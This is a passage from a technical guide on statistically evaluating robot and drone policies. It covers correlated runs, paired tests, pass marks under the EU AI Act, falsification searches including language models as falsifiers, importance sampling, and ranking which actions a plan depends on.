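Here m is the number of runs per layout and c is the correlation between results from the same layout. With 300 flights over ten layouts and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of runs is 300 / 6.8, or about 44. If all 300 succeed, they support a robustness of about 93.6% instead of 99.0%. In a deterministic simulator with the same seed and layout, c is 1, and 30 repeats give no more information than one run. The evaluator can't estimate c from flights that all succeed, so they have to take it from earlier tests or, better, use 300 different layouts.

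The loss can be large. In an example from outside robotics, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) calculates that 25,028 rows of data from 500 questions were worth about 812 independent rows.

The right unit to count depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a robot hand can grasp unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting the objects, so 200 attempts with five objects are a sample of five. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated robot does a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts from the state the last one left behind. The paper therefore counts the whole series as one unit, and warns that the usual statistical corrections for dependence between jobs are unreliable when there are few series.

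Runs on the same day can also share light, battery condition or an operator's habits. One of Cowling's models scored 7 out of 10 one day and 2 out of 10 six days later. The drop could be chance, but spreading the runs for each condition over several days reduces the risk that one unusual day determines the result.

### Comparing two systems

Comparing two policies takes more runs than most people expect. *Physical AI* calculates that each policy needs about 356 independent runs to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Cowling found that with ten runs each, two models must differ by about six successes for the difference to be significant. For example, a result of two successes against eight is significant, but one against six falls just short.

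Testing both systems on the same cases can reduce the number. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares its new model with π0.5 on all 10,030 variants of LIBERO-Plus:

| | π0.5 succeeded | π0.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| New model succeeded | 7,986 | 661 |
| New model failed | 484 | 899 |

McNemar's test uses only the 1,145 variants on which the two models had different results, because the other 8,885 don't help to tell the models apart. If the models were equally good, each would do better on about half of the 1,145, but the new model did better on 661. The probability of a split this uneven by chance is about 2 in 10 million. The new model's lead is 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.4. The standard error is 0.34 points, compared with about 0.50 if each model had been run on a separate set of variants. Pairing therefore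 reduced the standard error more than doubling the number of runs would have.

The test compares two trained models, however, so it is weaker evidence about the training methods behind them. When the researchers retrained their model with three other seeds, its score on one group of tasks ranged from 89.6% to 90.5%, a spread about half as large as its overall lead over the other model.

Pairing also helps only if the shared conditions influence the result. Repeated runs on Cowling's arm agreed hardly more often than chance, so matching the ball positions would help very little. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) didn't match starting positions across policies, so there are no pairs to compare.

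Evaluators often want to stop as soon as one system is clearly ahead. If they apply an ordinary significance test after every ten runs and stop at the first significant result, they will declare a winner between identical systems far more than 5% of the time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test that remains valid with repeated checks and can use partial progress as well as success or failure. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that such tests need up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed sample size, and recommends reporting success rates alongside progress scores.

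### Where the pass mark comes from

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't set a number for robustness. The instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and how they were measured, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The Commission's *Recital 74* page ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission is also supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*.

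These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as the law firm Cooley explains, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also exempts machinery from most of the direct high-risk duties and instead requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act already treated road vehicles and drones in a similar way, so Article 15 doesn't directly bind the maker of the delivery drone.

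Some rules for particular machines contain numbers, but these are rates per hour of operation. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions such as an emergency stop, and its highest grade requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The grade covers breakdowns of the stop function, but not bad decisions by a policy that is running without faults. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives one death per 10 million hours as an indicative criterion and lets manufacturers justify other measures. If driving without a death were the only evidence, demonstrating this rate would take about 30 million hours, or more than three years of non-stop driving by 1,000 vehicles, so testers need to search for such rare failures deliberately.

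For most tests, the operator therefore has to base the pass mark on the consequences of failure. If the drone will make 20,000 deliveries a year and the operator can accept 20 clearance violations in that time, the mark for clearance is 99.9%, and the evaluator needs about 3,000 flights without a violation. A late parcel does less harm, so punctuality can have a lower mark. The operator should set both marks before seeing any results.

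A system should pass only if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches the required success rate, because an estimate that only just reaches that rate is about as likely to be too high as too low. But many good systems will then fail a small test. If the required rate is 95%, the drone can fail at most three of 200 flights and still pass. A drone with a true success rate of 97% would do so only about 15% of the time. With 1,000 flights, up to 36 failures are allowed, and the same drone would pass about 88% of the time.

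Measuring a high success rate also requires accurate scoring. Cowling compared his handwritten results with the robot's recordings and found contradictions in 27 of 1,340 runs, or 2%. Most corrections changed a success to a failure. Scoring errors this frequent would make it impossible to distinguish a drone that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 97% of the time, however many times each flew.

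## Searching for failures that random runs miss

Suppose the drone breaks its clearance limit in one flight out of 3,000. A computer that simulates 288 random flights a day would produce such a failure about once every ten days. Random testing is slow because it doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose new ones. Falsification uses the margins of earlier runs, including successful ones, to search for conditions that make the system violate its requirement.

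### One search, step by step

1. Propose conditions, within limits that the evaluator has set.
2. Execute the run.
3. Compute its margin.
4. Use the margins so far to propose conditions that should produce a lower one.
5. Stop when a margin is negative or the budget runs out.

Suppose the drone turns a corner 28 seconds into its flight. The search can vary the strength of one gust, up to 8 m per second, and its start time, from 0 to 50 seconds. Everything else stays the same, and the search uses the margin for the clearance half of the requirement.

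| Run | Gust strength (m/s) | Gust begins (s) | Margin (m) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.8 | Try a stronger gust |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | Try a later gust |
| 3 | 6 | 25 | 0.3 | Try a still later gust |
| 4 | 6 | 40 | 0.5 | Return to run 3 and strengthen the gust |
| 5 | 7 | 25 | 0.2 | Delay the gust slightly |
| 6 | 7 | 28 | −0.1 | Stop |

The search found a failure in six runs without using the strongest gust, because timing mattered more than strength. If a failure occurs only when a gust exceeds 6.8 m per second and begins within a certain three-second window, randomly chosen gusts meet both conditions about once in 110 runs.

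The loop needs only one number from each run, the margin, so a manufacturer can hire an outside testing company without showing it the trace. Koll and colleagues' cryptographic method computes the margin while hiding the trace from the tester and the tester's requirement from the manufacturer. In their experiments, a search using this method needed no more tests to find bugs than one without it.

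### How a search chooses the next run

Simulated annealing changes the current conditions at random and always accepts a change that lowers the margin. It sometimes accepts a change that raises the margin, so that it doesn't get stuck:

probability of accepting a worse run = exp(−increase in margin / temperature)

The margin in run 4 is 0.2 m higher than in run 3. At a temperature of 0.2 m, the search would have a 37% probability of continuing from run 4. The search gradually lowers the temperature, and at 0.05 m the probability is 2%. The method assumes that similar conditions usually give similar margins and that it is feasible to make many runs. The first assumption is doubtful for learned controllers, because Zhang and colleagues found that their margins sometimes drop suddenly.

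Genetic algorithms work with many candidates at once, combining and altering the most promising ones. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) used a genetic algorithm to test two controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The first balances a pole on a cart, and the second drives a car that must climb out of a valley. Their tool, STARLA, also trains a model to predict which runs will contain a failure. STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of runs.

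A surrogate model is a cheap approximation that the search consults before it spends a real run. In Bayesian optimisation, the surrogate predicts the margin for any set of conditions, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. The search then tries conditions where the predicted margin is low or very uncertain. Kötz and colleagues point out that this works poorly when there are many conditions to vary. Their own surrogate, in a tool called FalConN, predicts the system's movement instead:

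1. Run the system with an input that jumps between its permitted limits.
2. Train a neural network on the trace to predict how the state changes.
3. Convert the network into a short formula, which an optimiser can handle more easily.
4. Compute the input that gives the formula the lowest margin.
5. Try that input on the real system. If the system passes, add the new trace to the data and return to step 2.

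The last step is essential because an input that causes a failure in the model may not cause one in the real system. In one successful case, the optimiser predicted a margin of −2.13 and the real system produced −2.01. The method assumes that a few traces are enough to learn the dynamics in the region where failures occur. Kötz and colleagues have not yet extended it to systems that switch between modes, as a drone does when it changes from flying to landing.

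Adaptive stress testing looks for the *most likely* failure. Engineers first applied it to collision-avoidance software for aircraft. The search chooses a disturbance at every time step, often with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and each run receives a score:

score = sum over all steps of ln(probability of the disturbance) − penalty if nothing failed

The penalty is large and grows with the margin, so the search first learns to cause failures and then to cause them with more likely disturbances. Suppose the drone fails after either a single gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or five independent pushes with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The log-probabilities sum to −6.9 for the gust and −11.5 for the pushes, so the gust ranks higher. This ranking depends on accurate probabilities. If real pushes tend to come in groups, five in a row are much more likely than the score implies.

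Adaptive stress testing also needs a simulator in which the tester can set each disturbance. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) note in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* that searches based on reinforcement learning suit long runs but need training from scratch for every system.

### A language model and a learned model on the same magnet

A language model can also propose the next run. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026), the language model receives the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results of up to ten earlier runs. Each result includes the margin, samples of the trace and the moment that determined the margin. The language model then returns one new set of inputs.

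In one task, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three moments gives a margin of +0.42, and full throttle throughout gives −0.21, which means the car broke the limit. GPT-5 mini, the main model in the study, found a failure on its first attempt in all ten searches. Ten random searches, each with up to 1,500 simulations, found none.

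Much of this is due to the names of the inputs. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, needed 1.4 simulations on average when given the requirement and told which inputs were the throttle and the brake. When given only numbered inputs and margins, it needed 25.2 and failed in one of ten searches.

The tasks come from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. GPT-5 mini did best on 12 of 21 requirements and tied for best on two more, although it had at most 100 simulations per search and the competing tools had 1,500. These benchmarks are public, so the model may have seen them in training.

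Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on one of the same systems, a magnet that a neural network keeps floating above a coil. The table shows how many of ten searches found a failure, followed by the average number of runs the successful searches needed. FReaK is a competition tool that also learns a model of the system.

| Requirement | Random (limit 1,500) | FReaK (limit 1,500) | GPT-5 mini (limit 100) | FalConN (limit 10) |
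|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle near a changing target | 10; 38.6 | 10; 2.0 | 1; 97.0 | 10; 3.0 |
| The same, with a wider tolerance | 0 | 10; 30.9 | 0 | 10; 2.4 |
| Move as specified in the first 3 seconds | 0 | 10; 192.3 | 10; 1.0 | 6; 4.8 |

GPT-5 mini did worse than random inputs on the first requirement but found the third failure immediately. GPT-5 nano also found it immediately, even without the names of the inputs, so a simple pattern that random inputs rarely produce is probably enough to cause it. FalConN did well where the language model did poorly, but the comparison isn't exact because FalConN could shape its inputs more freely. Kötz and colleagues also didn't count failures that appeared when the optimiser had not finished properly, although these would be useful to a tester.

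An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore use a language model for the first few runs and then switch to a numerical search. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per attempt on the car tasks, which is slow for a one-second simulation but acceptable for a five-minute drone simulation.

### The UAV testing competition

The competition that supplied the drone's 1.5 m limit compares such searches on a common task. It began in 2024 at SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing, and ran at both SBFT and ICST in 2025 and 2026. According to Shrinah and colleagues, the obstacles must be boxes that do not overlap and lie inside a 70 by 40 m rectangle. Each entrant's program could run up to 200 simulations per mission in 2024 and up to 100 in the two later years.

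The organisers then simulate up to 20 of the submitted layouts and adjust the points for closeness by the number of obstacles and the flight time:

test score = 10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes)

A layout with two obstacles that averages 2 points over a 4-minute flight scores 10 × 2 / (4 × 4) = 1.25. A layout with one obstacle and the same average and flight time would score 5. The formula gives higher scores to layouts with fewer obstacles, which also make a failure easier to explain.

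The organisers have given diversity more weight over time. In 2024, they reduced a program's score if its layouts led to similar flight paths. In 2025, they ranked programs separately for danger and diversity, and diversity counted for a quarter of the overall rank. In 2026, it counted for half, split equally between variety in the obstacles and variety in the flight paths.

Shrinah and colleagues scored their neural-network screen by these rules and found that it would have won in 2024 and 2025 and come second in 2026. The network learns from a single straight mission, and the program rotates and shifts layouts for other missions to match it. The program first collects the layouts with the lowest predicted clearance, then swaps in others also predicted to be dangerous if they add variety. On held-out layouts from the training mission, the typical prediction error was 0.50 m. The error was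 larger on all three competition missions, and largest on the one whose route crosses the obstacle area three times, because the network did not learn how a later part of the route can bring the drone back to the same obstacles.

Under the 2026 rules, 58 of the 60 layouts scored for their program were dangerous, compared with 21 of 60 for a rival called TLQD. But TLQD's scores for variety in flight paths were roughly 9 to 16 times higher, though part of this lead comes from harmless flights, which also count towards variety. For an engineer who wants to find as many causes of failure as possible, TLQD's 21 dangerous layouts could still be more useful than 58 similar ones.

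Shrinah and colleagues classify a flight as timed out if the drone doesn't finish its mission within 500 seconds, and they list these flights separately from dangerous ones. Of the 900 flights that the program used while searching, 73 timed out. An evaluator whose requirement includes a deadline would count them as failures.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

Of those 900 flights, 42% were dangerous, but the program chose layouts that looked dangerous, so an operator can't use that rate to estimate how often a PX4 drone flies too close to obstacles in service. An operator can't use the 10% rate among the random training layouts either, because their generator gave equal shares to categories such as small and large rotations, regardless of how common they are in real surroundings.

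Importance sampling can recover a failure rate from runs that deliberately include too many dangerous conditions. It gives each run a weight:

weight = probability of the conditions in service / probability of the conditions in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed runs / number of runs

Suppose strong gusts occur in 1% of deliveries, but the evaluator includes one in half of 1,000 test flights.

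| | Strong gust | No strong gust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flights in service | 1% | 99% |
| Share of test flights | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Failures | 100 of 500 | 0 of 500 |

The drone failed in 10% of the test flights, but the estimated failure rate in service is (100 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 0.2%. The standard error is about 0.02 percentage points. With 1,000 flights drawn from ordinary conditions, the evaluator would expect only two failures and a standard error of about 0.14 points.

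#### When the weights become unreliable

A few runs with large weights can dominate the estimate. If one of the 500 flights without a strong gust had failed, the estimate would have doubled to 0.4%. By the formula for failure-free runs, 500 successes show only that the failure rate in such flights is below about 0.6%. The overall rate could therefore be as high as 0.8%, despite the small standard error.

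Errors in the assumed frequencies carry over directly. If strong gusts occur in 2% of deliveries instead of 1%, the estimate should be 0.4%.

Weights also become unstable when the test alters many disturbances in each run, because the weights of all the steps multiply. A useful check is

effective number of runs = (sum of all weights)² / (sum of all squared weights)

In the gust example, the formula gives about 510 for 1,000 flights. Suppose the evaluator alters the wind slightly in each of a flight's 600 steps, so that each step has a weight of 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The average squared weight of a flight is 1.01⁶⁰⁰, or about 390, so 1,000 flights are equivalent to fewer than three unweighted ones. In a small test, the formula may give too high a number, because the rare flights with enormous weights may not have occurred yet.

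Simulated annealing and language models don't draw their runs from a known distribution, so an evaluator can't weight the failures they find. But those failures can guide a second test. If the search finds that gusts near the corner are dangerous, the evaluator can draw half of the new flights from such gusts and half from ordinary conditions. Because half the flights come from ordinary conditions, no weight can exceed 2.

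### How a search can mislead

If the evaluator allows scenarios with no safe solution, a search will find failures in them. Müller and colleagues tested a simulated ship against one other vessel, which also had to obey the traffic rules. They avoided larger groups because a search can easily create a situation in which the ship must hold its course for one vessel and give way to another. For the drone, the evaluator can check whether a safe route exists by giving a conventional route planner full knowledge of the obstacles and the wind.

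Many failures may have the same cause. After run 6 in the gust example, the search could produce twenty more failures near the same corner, with gusts of 7.0 to 7.4 m/s. Varying the test conditions doesn't solve this. Scored by the 2026 competition rules, Shrinah and colleagues' program had the most varied obstacles on every mission but ranked third or fourth of four for variety in flight paths. It is better to group failures by where they happened and which part of the requirement set the margin before working out which action caused them.

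The evaluator should rerun a failure found by a search before reporting it, because the failure may partly reflect chance, as the worst condition in a table of results may. When Shrinah and colleagues applied the 2024 rules, they simulated 60 of their program's dangerous layouts three more times and confirmed 53 of them.

#### A margin that gives no direction

If different conditions give the same margin, the search can't rank them. Suppose the gust example had used the margin of the whole requirement and the drone had always landed 0.1 m from the pad's centre. The margin for the landing half would then be 0.4 m. Runs 1, 2 and 4 would all have a margin of 0.4 m, so the search would not favour the stronger gust in run 2. Searching against each half of the requirement separately avoids this.

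GPT-5 mini had a similar problem with two requirements about a car's gears and found no failures for either. Because gears are whole numbers, the margin stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 until the requirement suddenly fails.

A conditional rule also guides the search poorly, because the ordinary margin combines how close the condition is to arising with how well the system responds when it does. Müller and colleagues separate these. Their search first brings the two vessels into an encounter in which the ship must give way, then tries to make that ship break the rule.

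#### Silence is not safety

For one of the gear requirements, GPT-5 mini used 1,000 simulations in ten searches without finding a failure. FReaK found one in every search, after 2.4 simulations on average. The bound for failure-free random runs doesn't apply to GPT-5 mini's 1,000 simulations because a search doesn't draw its runs at random.

The evaluator can check whether a search is able to find failures by planting a fault. For example, the evaluator could make the drone's software add 0.5 m to every measured distance while the drone turns left. If the search misses this fault, then finding no other failures is little evidence that none exist. A report of an unsuccessful search should state the method, the number of runs and the range of conditions the search could choose from.

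### Retraining on the failures found

Developers can add the failures to the training data, as Müller and colleagues did for their simulated ship. The ship had to reach a goal while giving way to the other vessel when the rules required it. In each training round, the program chose 16 starting situations and ran up to 320 simulations on each to find movements of the other vessel that made the ship break a rule. It added the resulting scenarios to a pool of up to 1,024, and the ship's policy then trained on scenarios from that pool. A comparison policy trained on random scenarios.

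The table compares the two approaches on 10,000 random scenarios and on 10,000 hard ones from the search. The ranges cover three search methods, including simulated annealing. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| | Trained on random scenarios | Trained on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests: obeyed the rule when it applied | 78% | 89–90% |
| Random tests: reached the goal | 75% | 44–47% |
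| Hard tests: obeyed the rule when it applied | 36% | 72–73% |
| Hard tests: reached the goal | 31% | 26–27% |

Training on failures made the ship much more likely to give way, but it reached its goal far less often. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off, since the retrained ship makes wider evasive turns. The reward may have contributed, because the ship lost 6 points for breaking a rule and gained only 3 for reaching the goal. A policy that often faces difficult encounters in training can therefore score well by being cautious.

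The benefit is also smaller if we count all voyages. The share of random tests with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%. The retrained ships obeyed the rule more reliably, but they had encounters where it applied in 33% to 38% of voyages, compared with 21% for the other ship.

The hard tests favour the retrained ships because Müller and colleagues drew the tests from the same pools of scenarios that the ships had trained on. Good results may therefore partly reflect familiarity. The random tests don't have this problem, but they contain few difficult encounters. Neither set of tests measures how easily a new search could find failures in the finished policies.

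After retraining the drone's policy, developers should run three kinds of test. Repeating the gust at the corner shows whether they fixed the known failure. Random flights kept out of training show whether the drone still delivers parcels on time. A new search, with the same budget and different random seeds, shows whether the drone now fails elsewhere, perhaps in a gust at the next corner. The earlier estimate of the failure rate no longer applies, because it describes the old policy.

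## Finding the vulnerable actions in a proposed sequence

Suppose a search finds that the drone breaks its clearance limit when a gust strikes near a corner. The trace shows when the drone came too close to the wall, but the cause may lie several actions earlier, for example in braking too late. To fix the failure, developers need to know which actions the flight depends on. They can find out by interfering with one action at a time and measuring how much the margin shrinks.

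### Disturbing one action at a time

1. Execute the sequence undisturbed and record its margin.
2. Go back to the same starting state and random seed, and run the sequence again with one action delayed, dropped, weakened or replaced.
3. Subtract the new margin from the original one.
4. Do this for every action, and rank the actions by the margin lost.

In this example, the drone follows a fixed plan of five actions. It flies down a street towards a wall, turns in front of it and releases a parcel over the pad. The drone's smallest clearance is 2.3 m, so the base margin is 0.8 m. The evaluator delays each action in turn by one second. Until the delayed action starts, the drone continues the previous one, and the other actions start on schedule.

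| Action | Effect of a one-second delay | Margin left (m) | Loss (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fly towards the wall at 2.0 m/s | The drone turns 2 m too soon, near a building on the inside of the bend | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2. Slow to 1.3 m/s | It gets 0.7 m closer to the wall | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3. Turn, so that it nears the wall at only 0.2 m/s | It gets 1.1 m closer to the wall | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| 4. Steer away from the wall, towards the pad | It gets 0.2 m closer to the wall | 0.6 | 0.2 |
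| 5. Release the parcel | It hovers for another second | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The turn ranks first, and it is the only action whose delay causes a violation. If the turn comes one second late, the drone approaches the wall at 1.3 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s for that second, which brings it 1.1 m closer.

The margin in the table measures only clearance. If the drone skipped the last action, the margin would still be 0.8 m, even though the parcel would never arrive. The evaluator should therefore rank the actions separately for each part of the requirement.

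Giving every action the same delay makes the losses easy to compare, but real delays may differ between actions. If the turn command is never more than 0.2 seconds late in service, the loss from its delay is at most 0.22 m. Braking is the more urgent problem if its command is often a full second late.

Small losses may also be noise. If the margins of identical flights typically vary by 0.1 m, the difference between two single flights is uncertain by about 0.14 m, so the loss of 0.1 m for the first action could be due to chance. Ten flights of each version would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.045 m.

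### Pairs of actions

Disturbing each of the five actions in three ways, such as delaying, weakening and dropping it, takes 5 × 3 = 15 reruns. Disturbing two actions in the same flight takes 90 reruns, because there are 10 pairs of actions and 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of disturbances for each pair. At 5 minutes per simulation, the single disturbances take 75 minutes and the pairs take seven and a half hours.

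Disturbing two actions together can reveal failures that single disturbances miss. If the drone only brakes late, its margin falls from 0.8 m to 0.1 m, and if it only steers away late, the margin falls to 0.6 m. If it does both, the losses add up because both bring it closer to the same wall, and the margin falls to −0.1 m. Losses at different walls would not add up this way, because the margin depends only on the closest approach. An evaluator who can't test every pair should therefore start with pairs of actions that reduce the same clearance.

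Delays can also cancel out. A late turn alone breaks the limit, but a late start followed by a late turn leaves a margin of 1.7 m, more than in the undisturbed flight. Four of the ten possible pairs of delays fail. Three of these include the late turn, so the only new failure is late braking combined with late steering.

Because of this cancelling, it is risky to save time by disturbing a group of actions together and clearing them all if the flight passes. When all five actions are a second late, the drone flies the same path a second later and keeps its margin of 0.8 m.

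The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of actions. For a policy that makes 600 decisions in a flight, testing actions one at a time would take 1,800 reruns, or about six days of simulation on one computer. Testing them in pairs would take 1.6 million reruns and more than 15 years.

### Replacing many decisions at once

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) avoids testing decisions one by one. It changes many decisions in each run and uses statistics to work out which mattered. The method needs a default action, usually "repeat the previous action". When a run first reaches a state, the program randomly selects whether to follow the policy there or take the default, and it keeps that choice if the run returns to the same state. The run passes if it meets a chosen condition, such as earning more than a certain reward.

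Few runs visit exactly the same state, so the program treats similar states as one. For the cart and pole, it rounds the position, speeds and angle. For the drone, it could combine all states in which the drone is in the same one-metre square and has roughly the same heading.

Suppose 100 drone flights pass both a corner and a straight stretch of street, and each flight has a 20% chance of using the default at either place. The counts might be as follows.

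| | Corner | Straight stretch |
|---|---|---|
| FP: followed the policy and passed | 60 | 50 |
| FF: followed the policy and failed | 20 | 30 |
| DP: used the default and passed | 2 | 12 |
| DF: used the default and failed | 18 | 8 |

At the corner, the drone passes 75% of flights when it follows the policy and 10% when it repeats its previous action. On the straight stretch, the figures are 62.5% and 60%, so the policy's decision hardly matters there.

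Pouget and colleagues turn these counts into scores with four formulas from software debugging, where testers look for lines of code that run mostly in failing tests. The formulas as printed in the paper would give high scores to decisions that accompany failure, so the versions below swap passes and failures to give high scores to decisions that the flight needs.

| Measure | Formula | Corner | Straight stretch |
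|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | (FP / (FP + DP)) / (FP / (FP + DP) + FF / (FF + DF)) | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Ochiai | FP / √((FP + DP) × (FP + FF)) | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Zoltar | FP / (FP + DP + FF + 10,000 × DP × FF / FP) | 0.0089 | 0.0007 |
| Wong-II | FP − FF | 40 | 20 |

Tarantula is the easiest to interpret, because a score of 0.5 means that the decision made no difference. All four formulas rank the corner above the straight stretch, but their rankings won't always match. No single formula is best for every program, so the researchers use all four.

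Nobody knows the true ranking for a complex policy, so the proposed ranking is tested indirectly. The test keeps the policy's decisions only in the top-ranked states, uses the default everywhere else, and counts how many states it must keep to recover 90% of the original performance. For the cart and pole, the proposed ranking needs 31% of the states, while a random ranking needs 65%. In a small grid world where the policy has to find a gap in a wall, the figures are 49% and 99%. In the Atari game Pong, they are 21% and 79%.

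The share of *states* can be misleading because a run may visit a few states repeatedly. In Space Invaders, the pruned policy follows the original policy in only 30% of states but in 93% of its steps. The method reached the 90% target in 17 of 23 Atari games, and in 13 of those the original policy made at least 84% of the decisions. The comparison also slightly favours the new ranking, because the researchers took the best of the four formulas at each point but made no such selection for the random ranking.

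An evaluator shouldn't simply look at the states that occur most often. In the cart and pole example, the pole spends most of its time near the vertical, but the decisions that matter most come when it is close to falling. In the grid world, turns matter more than steps along a straight line.

### How late each action can be

The table covers only one-second delays, so it doesn't show how much delay the drone can tolerate. Fox, Howey and Long studied such questions in 2006 by varying the timing of a plan's actions and checking whether the plan still worked. If actions 2, 3 and 4 each start up to one second late, with every delay in that range equally likely, the drone keeps its clearance in about 32% of flights. If the delays are at most half a second, it does so in about 94%.

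These percentages describe the plan as a whole. Later work computes *envelopes*, which are ranges of timing within which a plan is sure to succeed. If the drone starts on time, its envelope is

0.7 × braking delay + 1.1 × turning delay + 0.2 × steering delay ≤ 0.8

with the delays in seconds. The turn alone can be 0.73 seconds late, the braking 1.14 seconds and the steering 4 seconds. But these limits don't hold together, because each uses up the whole margin.

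In 2020, Cashmore and colleagues therefore looked for "decoupled" envelopes, which give each action its own range, so that any combination of delays within the ranges is safe. For the drone, one such envelope allows each of the three actions 0.4 seconds of delay, since 0.7 × 0.4 + 1.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Another allows 0.2 seconds for braking, 0.5 for the turn and 0.55 for steering away.

Neither envelope is better in general. If the turn is often nearly half a second late and the braking command almost never is, the second envelope will cover more flights. Brooks, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness in Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, criticise measures of flexibility that don't account for how likely different delays are. They measure a plan's robustness by its probability of success, given how each action's duration is likely to vary.

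Late commands can also come from the robot's own software. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues examine the layer that carries out requests from higher layers. The higher layers send these requests without waiting for each other. An evaluator can use the drone's envelope to judge whether the delays found in such a test are dangerous.

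### Whether outside events can break a plan

Some plans fail even when their timing is correct, because something else changes the surroundings. In *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events* (2024), Chrpa and Karpas asked whether such events could stop a given plan. They call a plan robust if no possible sequence of events can make a later action's precondition false or undo the goal at the end. Any number of events, including none, may occur between two actions.

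The method turns the question into a planning problem for an opponent who controls the events. The machine must carry out its actions in the planned order, and the opponent can insert events between them. The opponent wins if the machine can't take its next action. The goal is treated as the precondition of an imaginary last action, so the opponent also wins if the goal isn't met at the end. An ordinary planning program can then search for a winning sequence of events, which would show which action is vulnerable and how it fails. The plan is robust if the program proves that no such sequence exists.

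#### The underwater vehicle and the ship

In their example, an underwater vehicle must collect a sample. The sea is a grid, and each cell has two numbers. The vehicle starts in cell 1-1, and its plan has four actions:

1. Move from 1-1 to 1-2.
2. Move from 1-2 to 1-3.
3. Move from 1-3 to 1-4.
4. Collect the sample in 1-4.

The vehicle can enter a cell only if the cell is free. A ship in cell 2-3 can move into 1-3. The opponent lets the vehicle make its first move, then sends the ship into 1-3. The second action requires that cell to be free, so the plan fails.

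A planner can stop at the first solution it finds, which may not be the most harmful. In the same example, a ship destroys the vehicle by entering its cell. If the opponent waits until the vehicle has reached 1-3 and then sends the ship there, the vehicle can't take its third action or any later one. To find all the vulnerable actions, an evaluator can run the search once for each action, with the opponent trying to block that action.

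#### A faster check

Proving that the opponent can't win may take a very long time for large problems, so Chrpa and Karpas also offer a quicker check. Before each action, it lists every value that events could give each fact about the surroundings, and it never removes old values. In the example, cell 1-3 is listed as both free and occupied. The second action needs the cell to be free, so the check rejects the plan.

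Every plan that the quick check accepts is robust, but the check can reject robust plans. Suppose the ship has fuel for only two moves. Because the check never removes the fact "has fuel", it includes routes with more than two moves, and it may reject a robust plan because of a route the ship could never complete.

Both methods were tested on 18 small problems, six from each of three settings. Two settings involved underwater vehicles, and the third had robots carrying fragile items between rooms. An ordinary planner, which ignored the events, produced the plans. Both methods accepted the same 8 plans and rejected the other 10. Each run took less than 0.3 seconds, including the time to make the plan. Robust plans existed for all 18 problems, so the 10 failures were avoidable, although finding a robust plan can take much longer than checking one.

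#### When the check applies

This check needs no simulated flights and considers every combination of events, which no set of reruns could do. But it requires a written list of events and preconditions. For the drone, the list might include "a van parks beside the pad", but if nobody thought to list a crane, the check can't find a failure caused by one. The check also doesn't use probabilities, so a ship that crosses once a year counts as much as one that crosses every hour. It ignores how long things take, too, so it treats a ship as able to sail the length of its corridor while the vehicle moves one cell, and may reject plans that are safe in practice.

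The method suits plans made of large, well-defined actions. A learned policy that outputs ten velocity commands per second has no written preconditions to check, so the evaluator has to disturb it while it runs.

### Action chunks

When a policy executes actions in chunks, an action's vulnerability also depends on its position in the chunk. The 0.2 m drift in the earlier side-wind example assumes half-second chunks and a wind that starts just after an observation. If the wind starts a tenth of a second before the next observation, the drone drifts only 0.04 m. The evaluator should therefore repeat each disturbance at several points in the chunk, or a vulnerable action may look safe only because of when the disturbance started.

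Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether chunks help or harm. Vaaler, Job and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control*, compared several policies in simulation while disturbing the robot's motion. They added an error to every action:

error(t) = ρ × error(t − 1) + √(1 − ρ²) × σ × random(t)

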